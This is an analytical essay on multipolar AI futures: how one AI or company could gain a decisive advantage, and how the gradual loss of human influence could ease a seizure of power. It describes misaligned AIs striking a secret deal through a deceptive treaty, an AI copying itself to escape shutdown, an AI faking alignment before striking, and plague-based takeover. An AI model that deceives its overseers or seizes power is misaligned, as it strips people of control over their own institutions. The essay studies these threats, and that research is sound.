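Shifts in power are harder to deal with, because a side that expects to become weaker has reason to attack before its opponent can demand better terms. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in that position in November. Switching off most of the world's AI computing power helps by stopping Elara-3 from racing ahead. But Goldstein notes that some bargains themselves change the balance of power. In his example, whoever held the high ground of the Golan Heights gained an advantage in any later war. Designing Consensus-1 seems an extreme case of this, since hidden influence over the enforcer's goals could be worth more than any agreed share of space. The three AIs would have to watch each other's work very closely,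 and even after they finish, they aren't entirely sure that Consensus-1 will honour the deal.

The deal also depends on the order in which AIs gain their abilities. Clifton warns that early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build a successor that both sides trust. An AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might also fall dangerously far behind. Veld's AIs can both fight a war and design a successor together within about three months of Agent-4's arrival. If the ability to design a successor came two years after the ability to fight, they would have to survive those two years without an enforcer.

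AIs that can make binding promises could still commit to incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of one AI that commits to taking 50% of a resource while another commits to taking 70%. Neither will back down, so each does whatever it had planned to do if bargaining failed, which may mean fighting. One reader replied that the penalty needn't be so drastic, and proposed a rule under which two AIs that each demanded 51% would destroy a little of each other's share and end up with 47% each.

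In comments that the AI Futures Project published with the scenario, Kokotajlo writes that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes this outcome seriously because similar things often happen in his team's role-playing exercises. But he thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He also concedes that *AI 2027* was unrealistic in letting Agent-4 accept its shutdown without a fight.

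Veld finds it plausible that the deal would collapse into world war, and says he followed the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, and he doesn't know whether they reflect something real or a lack of imagination. The scenario is therefore a good demonstration of how a deal could work, but weak evidence that one is likely.

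### One enforcer with several beneficiaries

Whether this outcome is unipolar depends on whether anyone can challenge Consensus-1, not on how many parties benefit from it. Bostrom says a singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, and may do no more than enforce certain background conditions. One of the powers he lists is control over who gets which territory, which is much of what the secret agreement gives Consensus-1. But he says a world government wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. If Consensus-1 can still police Agent-4 and Deep-2 after they leave, the outcome is unipolar. Otherwise, they may eventually grow strong enough to ignore it, and several powers will be in competition again.

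This looks like a seizure of power by a coalition, carried out through a fraudulent treaty. The seizure is less obvious because no AI defeats the others and governments sign the treaty. But most of those governments think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and the Chinese government doesn't know that its own AI has made a separate bargain. The White House does know, but it agrees under the threat of conventional and biological weapons. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, people probably can't take back the power they have given it. Another reader of the AI Futures Project scenario argued that human officials would be able to approve Consensus-1's decisions but not check them. There is also no single decisive day, since a large country could still withdraw and restart its data centres in January 2028 but would find that much harder by December.

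A more familiar concentration of power follows. Elara-3 serves American goals. In the following decades, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and other countries join a world government led by the United States. Governments that hosted Agent-4 to avoid American dominance have helped bring that dominance about. People settle other galaxies and do extremely well, but they have permanently lost three-quarters of space. This might seem a good result to anyone who cares mainly about life on Earth, but a catastrophe to someone who cares about everything humanity could have become.

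### What a closer race changes

Veld identifies three main effects of a close race between several companies. Only one clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, which is that companies under more pressure have reason to shift computing power from making AI safe to making it better. He gives this effect little weight when comparing his scenario with *AI 2027*, because in that story OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment, and more competition couldn't reduce that by much.

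Competition also pushes companies to release powerful AI earlier, since they need customers and investors. This may make people safer, because the public sees what AI can do while there is still time to react. In the scenario, job losses and the four hospital deaths anger people months before the Agent-4 memo leaks, so the government responds more forcefully to the leak. A single company with a long lead could keep its best AI to itself, and outsiders might not learn about a problem until much later. Veld expects wider release to reduce both the risk of a small group gaining too much power and the risk of losing control of AI.

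This protection depends on companies releasing their models and on people caring about what happens next. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected corporations, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. So a company in a close race may hold back a model it considers dangerous, though in this case some outsiders still got access and the public learned of the danger. A reader of the AI Futures Project post doubted that four deaths would change much, and guessed that an AI accident would have to kill about 10,000 people to shift opinion that far. Nobody can know the number in advance, but a scenario in which four deaths are enough to change public opinion is fairly optimistic.

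The third effect is greater variety. More companies at the frontier make it more likely both that at least one builds an aligned AI and that at least one builds a misaligned AI. Veld is unsure which matters more. An aligned AI has the advantage of telling the truth, because somebody may eventually find the holes in a false story, and it can expect human support once people work out which AI to trust. A misaligned AI can break laws, cause harm and act without permission. If attack is easier than defence in even one important area, such as biological weapons or hacking, it can concentrate there. In the scenario, human support gives Elara-3 the computing power it needs to catch up, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 still do enough damage to win most of what they want.

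Having several companies also helps only if they do different things. Elaris gets an aligned model partly because it kept its AI's reasoning readable when its rivals didn't, and partly because it could use NeuroMorph's safety research. Veld also says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. On a more pessimistic view, a third or fourth company might add another misaligned AI to the negotiations without adding anyone to represent human interests.

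## How one competitor could pull ahead when progress is gradual

In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, AI goes from helping researchers to outclassing them within about a year, so a lead of a few months is a large advantage. Many people expect a slower change, spread over years and shared among many companies and countries. Whether one competitor could still pull far enough ahead to seize power depends on how its lead changes as everyone speeds up, and on whether the others can copy it, combine against it or threaten it in the meantime.

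### A thirty-year lead, squeezed into months

Kokotajlo (2019), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project or AI could get such an advantage even if progress is gradual. He granted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. On that premise, he thought there was a 30% or greater chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. Others who accept the premise often conclude that no single project could get a decisive strategic advantage, because many parties would share in the progress and coalitions would form against the front-runner.

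His evidence is mostly military. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and the main limit on how many thirty-year-older planes a fighter could shoot down would be its ammunition. He borrows the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning, and guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and AI makes everything move 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough in the future, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

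The historical comparisons are guesses, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. They also overstate the advantage of an army sent back in time. A German army sent back to 1910 would have found nobody able to supply fuel in the quantities its tanks and aircraft needed. But it seems right that, in that period, a few decades of technology could outweigh a large difference in numbers. Several great powers advanced together and kept each other in check, so no country took over the world.

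Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show that one project could pull ahead without innovating faster than all the others combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use the published ideas, so to stay in front, the leader only needs more secret ideas than any other single project has. If having more ideas also makes it easier to find new ones, the gap grows.

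Secrets get out through leaks, spies and products that others can copy. Kokotajlo expected leaking and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries straight away, since an AI company can operate for years on its investors' money, as DeepMind was then doing. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company.

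In his sketch, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks later cut its lead to six months. By then, he writes, progress is so fast that six months is like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give only 5 to 50 years, so towards the slower end of his range the lead would be well short of the thirty years he needs.

### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

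A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake. He explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in calendar time.

Suppose AI research produces 100 ideas a year, and the leader is 100 ideas ahead. The follower is then a year behind. If AI speeds up research tenfold for everyone, to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100-idea lead puts the follower only about five weeks behind. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need to be 1,000 ideas ahead.

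The value of a lead therefore depends on whether followers also catch up faster when progress speeds up. If progress becomes ten times faster and followers still need a year to catch up, the leader is ahead by ten years of progress at the old pace. If the time they need also shrinks tenfold, the leader is ahead by only one year of progress at the old pace, as it was before the speed-up. The 2019 argument depends on the first case, but its toy model showed only that the leader's stock of secrets would grow.

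Which case applies depends largely on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind supplied 90% of the push on both cars. Their speed then rises a lot while the distance between them grows only slightly, so the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He says that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

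He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely progress is shared, the more strongly this effect works against any single winner. He still believed that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era and that leads of a few months to three years are common today. He also thought that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. The 30% figure is a guess, but he was right to focus on the share of progress that the leader makes itself and can keep.

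The review also reports that Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology. He usually imagines that the company's AIs have already taken control of it. If a company could take over a government this way, its small size protects people less than it seems to.

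One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on how many ideas ahead the leader is, rather than how much calendar time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". In the example above, 100 secret ideas might be just as useful in a fight whether the follower needs a year or five weeks to match them, but in the second case the leader would have only five weeks to use them.

### How a lead could grow

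If all developers speed up, the leader keeps its lead only if something makes it advance faster than its followers. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that because an AI is software, its owner can copy it perfectly at no cost and run it on all the available hardware, and it may be able to improve itself. They expect that even if several very capable AIs appeared at the same time, small differences between them would compound, perhaps until one dominated the others.

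They make this argument only in words, however, and their formal model describes one economy rather than several competitors. In that model, once machines can do all the work, long-run output grows about as fast as the economy accumulates computers and robots. Two rivals that both grew at this rate would always keep the same relative size. A small advantage compounds only if being larger or more capable also makes a competitor grow faster.

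Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores that possibility. Today an economy can't quickly turn output into more workers, but with advanced AI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. The article represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment works out as kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. In the equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite at the moment when a country half its size has merely doubled. Physical limits would stop growth long before that, and the article notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much at all. But if growth did follow this pattern for a while, the leader could end up with nearly all the world's output without attacking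 anybody or breaking any international norm.

The simple version ignores trade. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States could conceivably reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A country might also grow by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. But this would only preserve the front-runner's existing dominance unless it could take a disproportionate share of those resources.

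A competitor might not need a general lead. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala argues that an AI might only need to be better at one kind of attack than people are at defending against it. In his example, an AI is very good at biological warfare but only moderately good at production and logistics. It releases plagues that ruin human society, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and occupy abandoned buildings.

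Sotala's main restriction is that the AI must be able to rebuild afterwards. An AI that depends on power stations run by people would destroy itself by destroying them, though it might take the risk if it expected people to shut it down soon. This restriction weakens as companies automate power and manufacturing, so slow progress could remove it before any AI has a large lead. An AI that valued the lives of people now living would need a less destructive method, which would probably require more ability.

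Sotala compares an AI with humanity, though, not with other AIs. A plague would not directly harm a rival AI that already had its own automated power stations and factories. The attack could end human control and still leave two or more AIs competing.

### Can the others copy the leader?

Forethought considers imitation the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest. Countries behind the frontier have often grown quickly by adopting what others invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that gives better answers when given more computing time, one graph of its results made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI a company sells access to, or buy a new robot or chip and take it apart.

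Trade makes secrecy even harder. American AI could supply expert knowledge in huge amounts, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would earn the most by having their AI direct production abroad. If it ran German factories, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. The US government could forbid this, but American companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to China.

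No country can yet make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on specialised work in several other countries, so a sudden end to trade could cut output everywhere. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss or withdraw from trade gradually. If output fell to a third but then doubled every year, the leader would recover in less than two years. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It considers a single company less likely to succeed, but still finds that "strikingly plausible".

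Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that no such effort would be necessary. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need months or years to take apart a Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would be doing the secret work and no human employee would know enough to be worth recruiting.

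The article's author asked why copying shouldn't speed up as much as inventing does, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo was thinking of followers without AI comparable to the leader's, while the author was thinking of followers who had it. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil all had AI workforces as good as the leader's, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. The author accepted that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, German companies using Chinese AI that was six months behind could plausibly be too slow to catch up.

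They still disagreed about what happens next. Improvements in AI software might run out, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then took many more years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the two kinds of growth to overlap, so that the leader already controls more than half of the useful machinery by the time anyone matches its AI. He also doubts that a supplier such as ASML could insist on a large share of the profits, because a company with superhuman AI could hack it, buy it or hire away its staff. But when he gave the example of Israel being six months ahead of a United States with more than ten times its computing power, he conceded that the Americans would probably catch up fast.

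So imitation protects followers mainly if they have good AI to imitate with. If the leader sells its best models abroad, its customers can use them to copy everything else it makes, unless it finds a way to prevent that. If it sells only older models, as Kokotajlo expects, followers fall behind in their ability to copy as well as in what they have already built. The leader therefore partly controls the followers' delay, which decided the value of a lead in the example above.

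### Coalitions, nuclear weapons and sabotage

Other countries and companies could also pool their research, but Kokotajlo's 2019 article gives two reasons why this might not work. A coalition to share AI research would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. And a successful coalition would be one more project that might itself get a decisive strategic advantage. The second reason is true but weaker than it seems, since an alliance of forty governments would probably be harder for one faction to misuse than a company would be. His toy model also implies that coalition members would have to keep their discoveries secret from the leader while sharing them with each other, because the leader can use anything they publish.

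Forethought suggests that the coalition's members might fear being outgrown in turn. Suppose a hundred people control equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology, or a government able to prevent breakaways, could overcome that fear.

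Nuclear weapons may restrain a leader more than any coalition could. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that even a country with a very large lead in AI couldn't impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. They pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters the Russians care enough about.

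To escape this limit, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences that could stop whatever remained. AI might help with each. For example, it could combine data from thousands of sensors to look for submarines, or search satellite images for mobile launchers. But missing even one submarine could be disastrous, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival can also cheaply make its weapons harder to find, using decoys, recordings of submarine noise and netting over roads. A cyberattack on the command networks may be the most plausible route. However, no country can test a cyberattack or a first strike on the real target beforehand, so it would be very hard to be nearly certain of success.

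Winter-Levy thinks the important question is whether AI improves a country's ability to attack faster than its rivals adapt. If it does, the rivals will be vulnerable at times. They would probably notice an ocean full of new sensors and have time to respond, but they might not notice software that suddenly made much better use of intelligence the leader was already collecting. So even a gradual build-up of AI could give the leader a brief and largely invisible opportunity, although the leader would still need extraordinary confidence to act on it.

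Deterrence also doesn't cover some routes to power. A country that slowly outgrows its rivals never gives them an obvious moment when a nuclear threat would be believable. A company that gains influence over its own government isn't attacking a foreign power. And a misaligned AI might not be deterred by a retaliatory strike that killed the people around it, if enough of its computers survived.

Rivals could instead try to stop the leader before its advantage became decisive. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country seemed about to gain AI that would let it dominate its rivals, the rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. Since every country would expect this response, none would try to gain such a lead.

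Critics doubt that rivals could tell when a project had become dangerous, or agree in advance on what should trigger sabotage. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, which a submarine crew can carry out after a strike, but sabotage has to come early, while the evidence is still uncertain. A large advance in methods might leave no trace outside the data centre. The threat would also do little against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, as Agent-4 does in Veld's scenario. And a country that expected sabotage could hide or disperse its computers, making its progress harder to judge and a mistaken attack more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a Foresight Institute post, warns that the mere belief that someone was about to take over could provoke a catastrophic pre-emptive attack. Threats of sabotage might therefore keep a race close but raise the risk of war.

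African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that rough equality between the United States and China is probably necessary for any agreement on AI, just as nuclear arms control came only after the Soviet Union had matched the United States. The article treats a gap of about seven months as equality, which is reasonable at today's pace, but the same gap would matter far more if research sped up and China stayed as many months behind.

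### When a close race stays close

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model can combine these arguments in one calculation. In the model, the leading AI wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and defence added together. Suppose an attack takes 300 days, a defence takes 150 days and the follower is 60 days behind. The defence is ready on day 210, before the attack finishes, and both AIs survive. If AI makes attack and defence ten times faster, the attack takes 30 days and the defence 15. If the follower is still 60 days behind, its defence isn't ready until day 75 and the leader wins. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 6 days, the defence is ready on day 21 and both survive.

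In the model, a speed-up that affects everything equally doesn't change the result, but the leader can win a close race if the followers' lag shrinks more slowly than the time it takes to attack. A slowdown can have the opposite effect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a case in which the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes the attack and the defence each take half as long again but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126. Limiting the computing power available to AIs might therefore keep several of them in contention even if nobody's lead gets shorter.

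The model predicts a single winner if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. The paper argues provisionally that both conditions are fairly likely. If attacker and defender each have only enough resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. With much larger resources, the defender may find nearly all the flaws and could then have the advantage.

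In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) takes the opposite view of defence. Followers only need to be able to resist the leader, which Wu thinks usually takes less time than gaining the ability to dominate. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb came in 1945, and even then the United States didn't control the world. As this example shows, a breakthrough can come years before the power it eventually brings. However, the Soviet Union gained its security by building its own bomb rather than a defence against the American one, so it had to match the leader, and it had several years to do so.

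Whether a leader attacks also depends on what it stands to lose. In a later version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, each AI weighs the value of victory against what it would lose by failing. If it would lose nothing, any chance of success is enough reason to attack. Valuable trade and the threat of retaliation can therefore prevent an attack that would probably have worked. Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the attacker must divide its resources to defeat them all. So does uncertainty about which AI is ahead, since an AI that may be about to be attacked has more reason to defend itself. The model leaves out bargaining, which could preserve several powers or, if the AIs merged, produce a single one without a fight. The paper also warns that adding more developers makes it harder for people to agree not to build such AIs.

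A close race is likely to stay close if most useful research is public or soon becomes so, if followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and if they can prepare defences before anyone can complete an attack. It is also more likely to stay close if no country or trading bloc has more than half of the economy that matters for further growth. One competitor is more likely to break away if it makes a large share of the progress itself and keeps it secret, if it stops selling its best AI, or if it finds a form of attack that the others can't quickly defend against.

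These conditions can change during the race. In the early years, researchers publish, change jobs and talk to each other, and companies need customers, so discoveries spread. Later, if AIs do most of the research inside a few data centres, fewer people will know enough to leak anything useful, and a company or government may decide that its best model is too valuable to sell. The reasons a race stayed close for its first ten years could therefore stop applying.

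## Gradual loss of human influence followed by a seizure of power

Anyone who wants to take over a country has so far needed many of its people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and enough workers have to turn up to keep the economy going. An AI developer that pulled ahead of all its competitors would still need that cooperation today. But AI that replaces people in those jobs removes the need for it, possibly years before anybody tries to seize power.

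### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states broadly serve human needs, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

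Employers have to pay their workers and treat them tolerably because workers can leave or go on strike. Workers spend their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. Once competition has pushed employers to replace their staff with AI, strikes do them little harm, and people have less to spend.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. Most get their revenue largely from taxes on people who work, so they have reason to educate those people, keep them healthy and listen to them. A rentier state, which gets its revenue from a resource such as oil, needs much less from its citizens and tends to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could put every government in this position by letting it collect its revenue from automated companies. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical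 "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

Rentier states are an imperfect comparison. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one, so good institutions can apparently survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on its people. But even the richest oil states still need people to run hospitals and police the streets. No government has ever been able to do without human workers altogether, so there is no historical evidence on whether institutions would survive that.

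A dictator who ignores public opinion still depends on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues treat their ability to refuse as one of the last limits on what a state can do to its people, and automated security forces would remove that limit.

### How the losses reinforce each other

As people lose influence over the economy, it could become harder for them to use the state to correct the problem. If wages fell, voters could demand that the state tax AI companies and share out the money, but by then the companies could be using their wealth to influence politicians, and their AIs could be producing most of what voters read. A government that held back automation might also fall behind other countries in wealth and military strength, so even sympathetic officials would have reason to allow it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, losses of human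 influence over the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another in this way until people can no longer reverse them. In the worst case, people don't understand how the government makes its decisions, and security systems stop protests before they start.

Kulveit and colleagues present the gradual loss of human influence as an alternative to an abrupt takeover, and it doesn't require any AI to seek power. Their paper therefore doesn't show that a seizure of power would follow.

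However, one of the co-authors acknowledged in an online reply to a critic that the paper doesn't develop the relationship with takeover very much. He said much of his interest in gradual disempowerment comes from his belief that it makes a takeover more likely, "in a similar but more general way" to an AI race. He added that his co-authors might not agree with everything in the reply. He didn't explain the mechanism, but a plausible reading is that a race gives developers reasons to take risks, while gradual disempowerment leaves everyone else less able to resist if something goes wrong.

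### Which checks on a seizure would be gone

The paper supports the claim that several kinds of human influence could weaken. A two-stage scenario also requires that these kinds of influence restrain anyone trying to seize power, which seems fairly safe to assume, and that someone takes advantage of their absence, which is much less certain.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders matters most in the first hours of a coup. A general who wants to arrest the government needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and any of them might warn someone or change sides. If most of the force consists of drones and robots, he may only need control of their software. Kulveit and colleagues discuss refusal mainly as a limit on how a state treats its citizens, so applying it to a coup extends their argument slightly.

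Strikes matter after a seizure of power, when the new ruler has to keep the country running. In the paper, strikes and unions give workers influence over the economy. A general strike against a coup uses that same influence to make the country worthless to whoever has just taken it. If AI ran the ports, power stations and government offices, a ruler could ignore a general strike for months.

Dependence on taxes restrains a ruler more slowly. A ruler who frightens skilled workers into leaving, or into doing as little as possible, collects less money and has to offer them concessions. Kulveit and colleagues' point about rentier states applies here, because a ruler who lived on revenue from AI would have little reason to make such concessions. But this check has never been very reliable, and many dictators have stayed in power while their economies shrank.

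Lost expertise could make a seizure harder to undo. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose skills as AI takes over the work that taught them. Suppose a misaligned AI gains control of an electricity grid, and the last engineers who could run the grid by hand retired ten years ago. People could still switch the AI off, but then they would have no electricity. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but the loss of skills they expect could lead to one.

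Finally, people have to notice that someone has seized power. Most people would recognize a coup if tanks surrounded a parliament. But if AI systems draft the laws, allocate the budget and direct the police, and few people understand how, a change in who controls those systems might look like a software update. Kulveit and colleagues describe government becoming too complicated for people to follow. They don't say that a plotter could use that complexity to hide a takeover, but it seems likely.

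These checks probably wouldn't disappear at the same time. Companies may automate office work well before governments automate armies, so a country's workers could lose most of their ability to strike while it still had human soldiers who could refuse orders. The decision to automate the army would then matter far more than further office automation, even if both looked like ordinary modernisation. A would-be dictator might also act before all the checks had gone, for fear that someone else would seize power first.

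### Who could take advantage

Kulveit touched on this question when replying to Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism of the paper. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked how the leaders of states could lose power if their AIs were aligned. Kulveit answered that it depends on whom the AIs are aligned to. If the US government's AIs serve the state as an institution, officials end up approving decisions they have no real power over. If the AIs serve one person, such as the president, the country changes from a republic to a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the American state and its citizens to fight that.

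But Kulveit's own paper argues that citizens could gradually lose their means of fighting. A president who tried to seize power early would face officers who might disobey and workers who might strike, so Kulveit's answer is a good reason to doubt that an early attempt would succeed. It is a weak reason to doubt an attempt made after AI had replaced most of those officers and workers, because the president would then face much less resistance.

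AIs that serve the institution might replace some of the lost protection. An AI could refuse an illegal order without risking a career or family. That would help only if no single person could change its instructions. A plotter has to win over human soldiers one unit at a time, but one change to a model could affect every copy. The company that supplies the model may also be able to change it, so its executives could be in as strong a position to seize power as the president.

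The AIs that replace people in the paper don't have to want power, so a takeover by a misaligned AI needs a further assumption. One of those AIs might have hidden its goals all along, or a later model might have different goals. One of the paper's co-authors, replying to Davidson, also suggested that people might knowingly build power-seeking AIs and hand power over to them, even if they could build AIs that don't seek power.

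One reader in the same discussion connected the two dangers by observing that if people stayed economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. An AI that needs human workers has reason to keep them alive and reasonably healthy, whatever its other goals. Another participant added that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, though some have. Being economically needed therefore seems to give people some protection against a bad ruler, human or AI, and automation gradually removes it.

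But losing human checks doesn't by itself produce a single winner. If three companies each run AI for a different part of the government, any one of them may be able to stop the other two. One would still have to pull ahead of the others, or several would have to make a deal. The gradual loss of human influence might also remove the motive for a seizure. A company whose AIs already run most of a country gets most of what it wants without risking a coup. It would have reason to seize power mainly if it feared that voters or courts could still take away its control, or that a competitor was about to do so first.

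Both sides of the argument have cited the decline of European monarchy. Kulveit compared future human leaders to British kings, in whose name the state still collects taxes, though the kings have no real say in how it spends the money. One reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the decline wasn't smooth at all. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, having seen what happened to kings who resisted. The reader thought the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries, after which other countries would surrender to their AIs without a fight.

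The same reader also suggested a slower, less important cause. Most of the best writers were commoners, the aristocracy read them, and some aristocrats came to agree that the people should have more power. Another participant pointed out that kings had once been useful to the nobility for settling disputes, and that they lost this justification as they gathered more power. On this account, slow changes made kings easier to remove, but removing them still took several violent conflicts. This case shows that a gradual loss of influence and a sudden seizure can be parts of the same transfer of power, though one historical case can't show that AI would follow the same pattern.

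### Would an AI wait for this?

Sometimes one party causes the gradual decline itself. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) gives the example of organised crime taking over a city. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success makes the next crime harder to stop. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suggest that unless a misaligned AI's abilities grew extremely fast, its takeover would probably include a similar period in which it used the resources it had to gather more. They admit they have no tight argument for this.

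One reader of *Disempowerment spirals* thought a misaligned AI would do better to pretend to be aligned and then strike suddenly, because the public already distrusts AI and would have time to react if an AI visibly gathered power. This is a good objection to a plan in which the AI has to weaken society by itself, but it is weaker if companies and governments have already replaced most of the people who could resist with AI. The AI could then behave well for years, as the reader suggested, and face far fewer obstacles when it acted.

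This scenario requires the gradual loss of influence to last long enough to make a seizure of power easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects that other failures could come earlier and faster, especially if people fail to align the first superintelligent AI. He still considers gradual disempowerment a major problem, including in worlds that survive those failures. Armies and power grids might still depend heavily on people if a takeover came within a year of AI becoming able to replace most workers, and the attacker would then need another way to get around those people.

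### Can the gradual problems wait?

Davidson thinks researchers should prioritize work on AI takeover and on coups by people using AI. By the time either danger is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and the AIs or people behind it will resist attempts to stop them. He suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until it is happening, because it would unfold openly over years. People would understand it much better by then and could use powerful AI to help deal with it.

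For many of the problems this seems right. A government that sees wages falling in 2032 can design a better tax than anyone could now. But Davidson treats gradual disempowerment and takeover as separate dangers. If replacing human soldiers and engineers with AI makes a takeover easier, people have to deal with that part of the problem before the takeover, and they may get no more warning of it than of the takeover itself. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt's example of the city is also a problem for Davidson's view, because if a city waits to act until organised crime is an emergency, its police may already work for the gang.

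People may also see a problem clearly and still do little about it. Governments have acted slowly on climate change despite decades of detailed warnings, and AI companies continue to race while their own leaders talk about catastrophe. Davidson could reply that aligned AI would make agreements easier. One participant in the discussion accepted that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent such failures, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today.

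### Would people still own everything?

Davidson also doubts the paper shows that people would lose economic power. AI may end human wages, but people own the companies, so they would still receive the profits, and superhuman AI could invest the money for them. AIs could copy themselves cheaply, so if they earned wages, competition would push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. The state could also tax their income. If AIs received 80% of all income and people 20%, a 50% tax on the AIs, paid out to people, would raise the human share to 60%.

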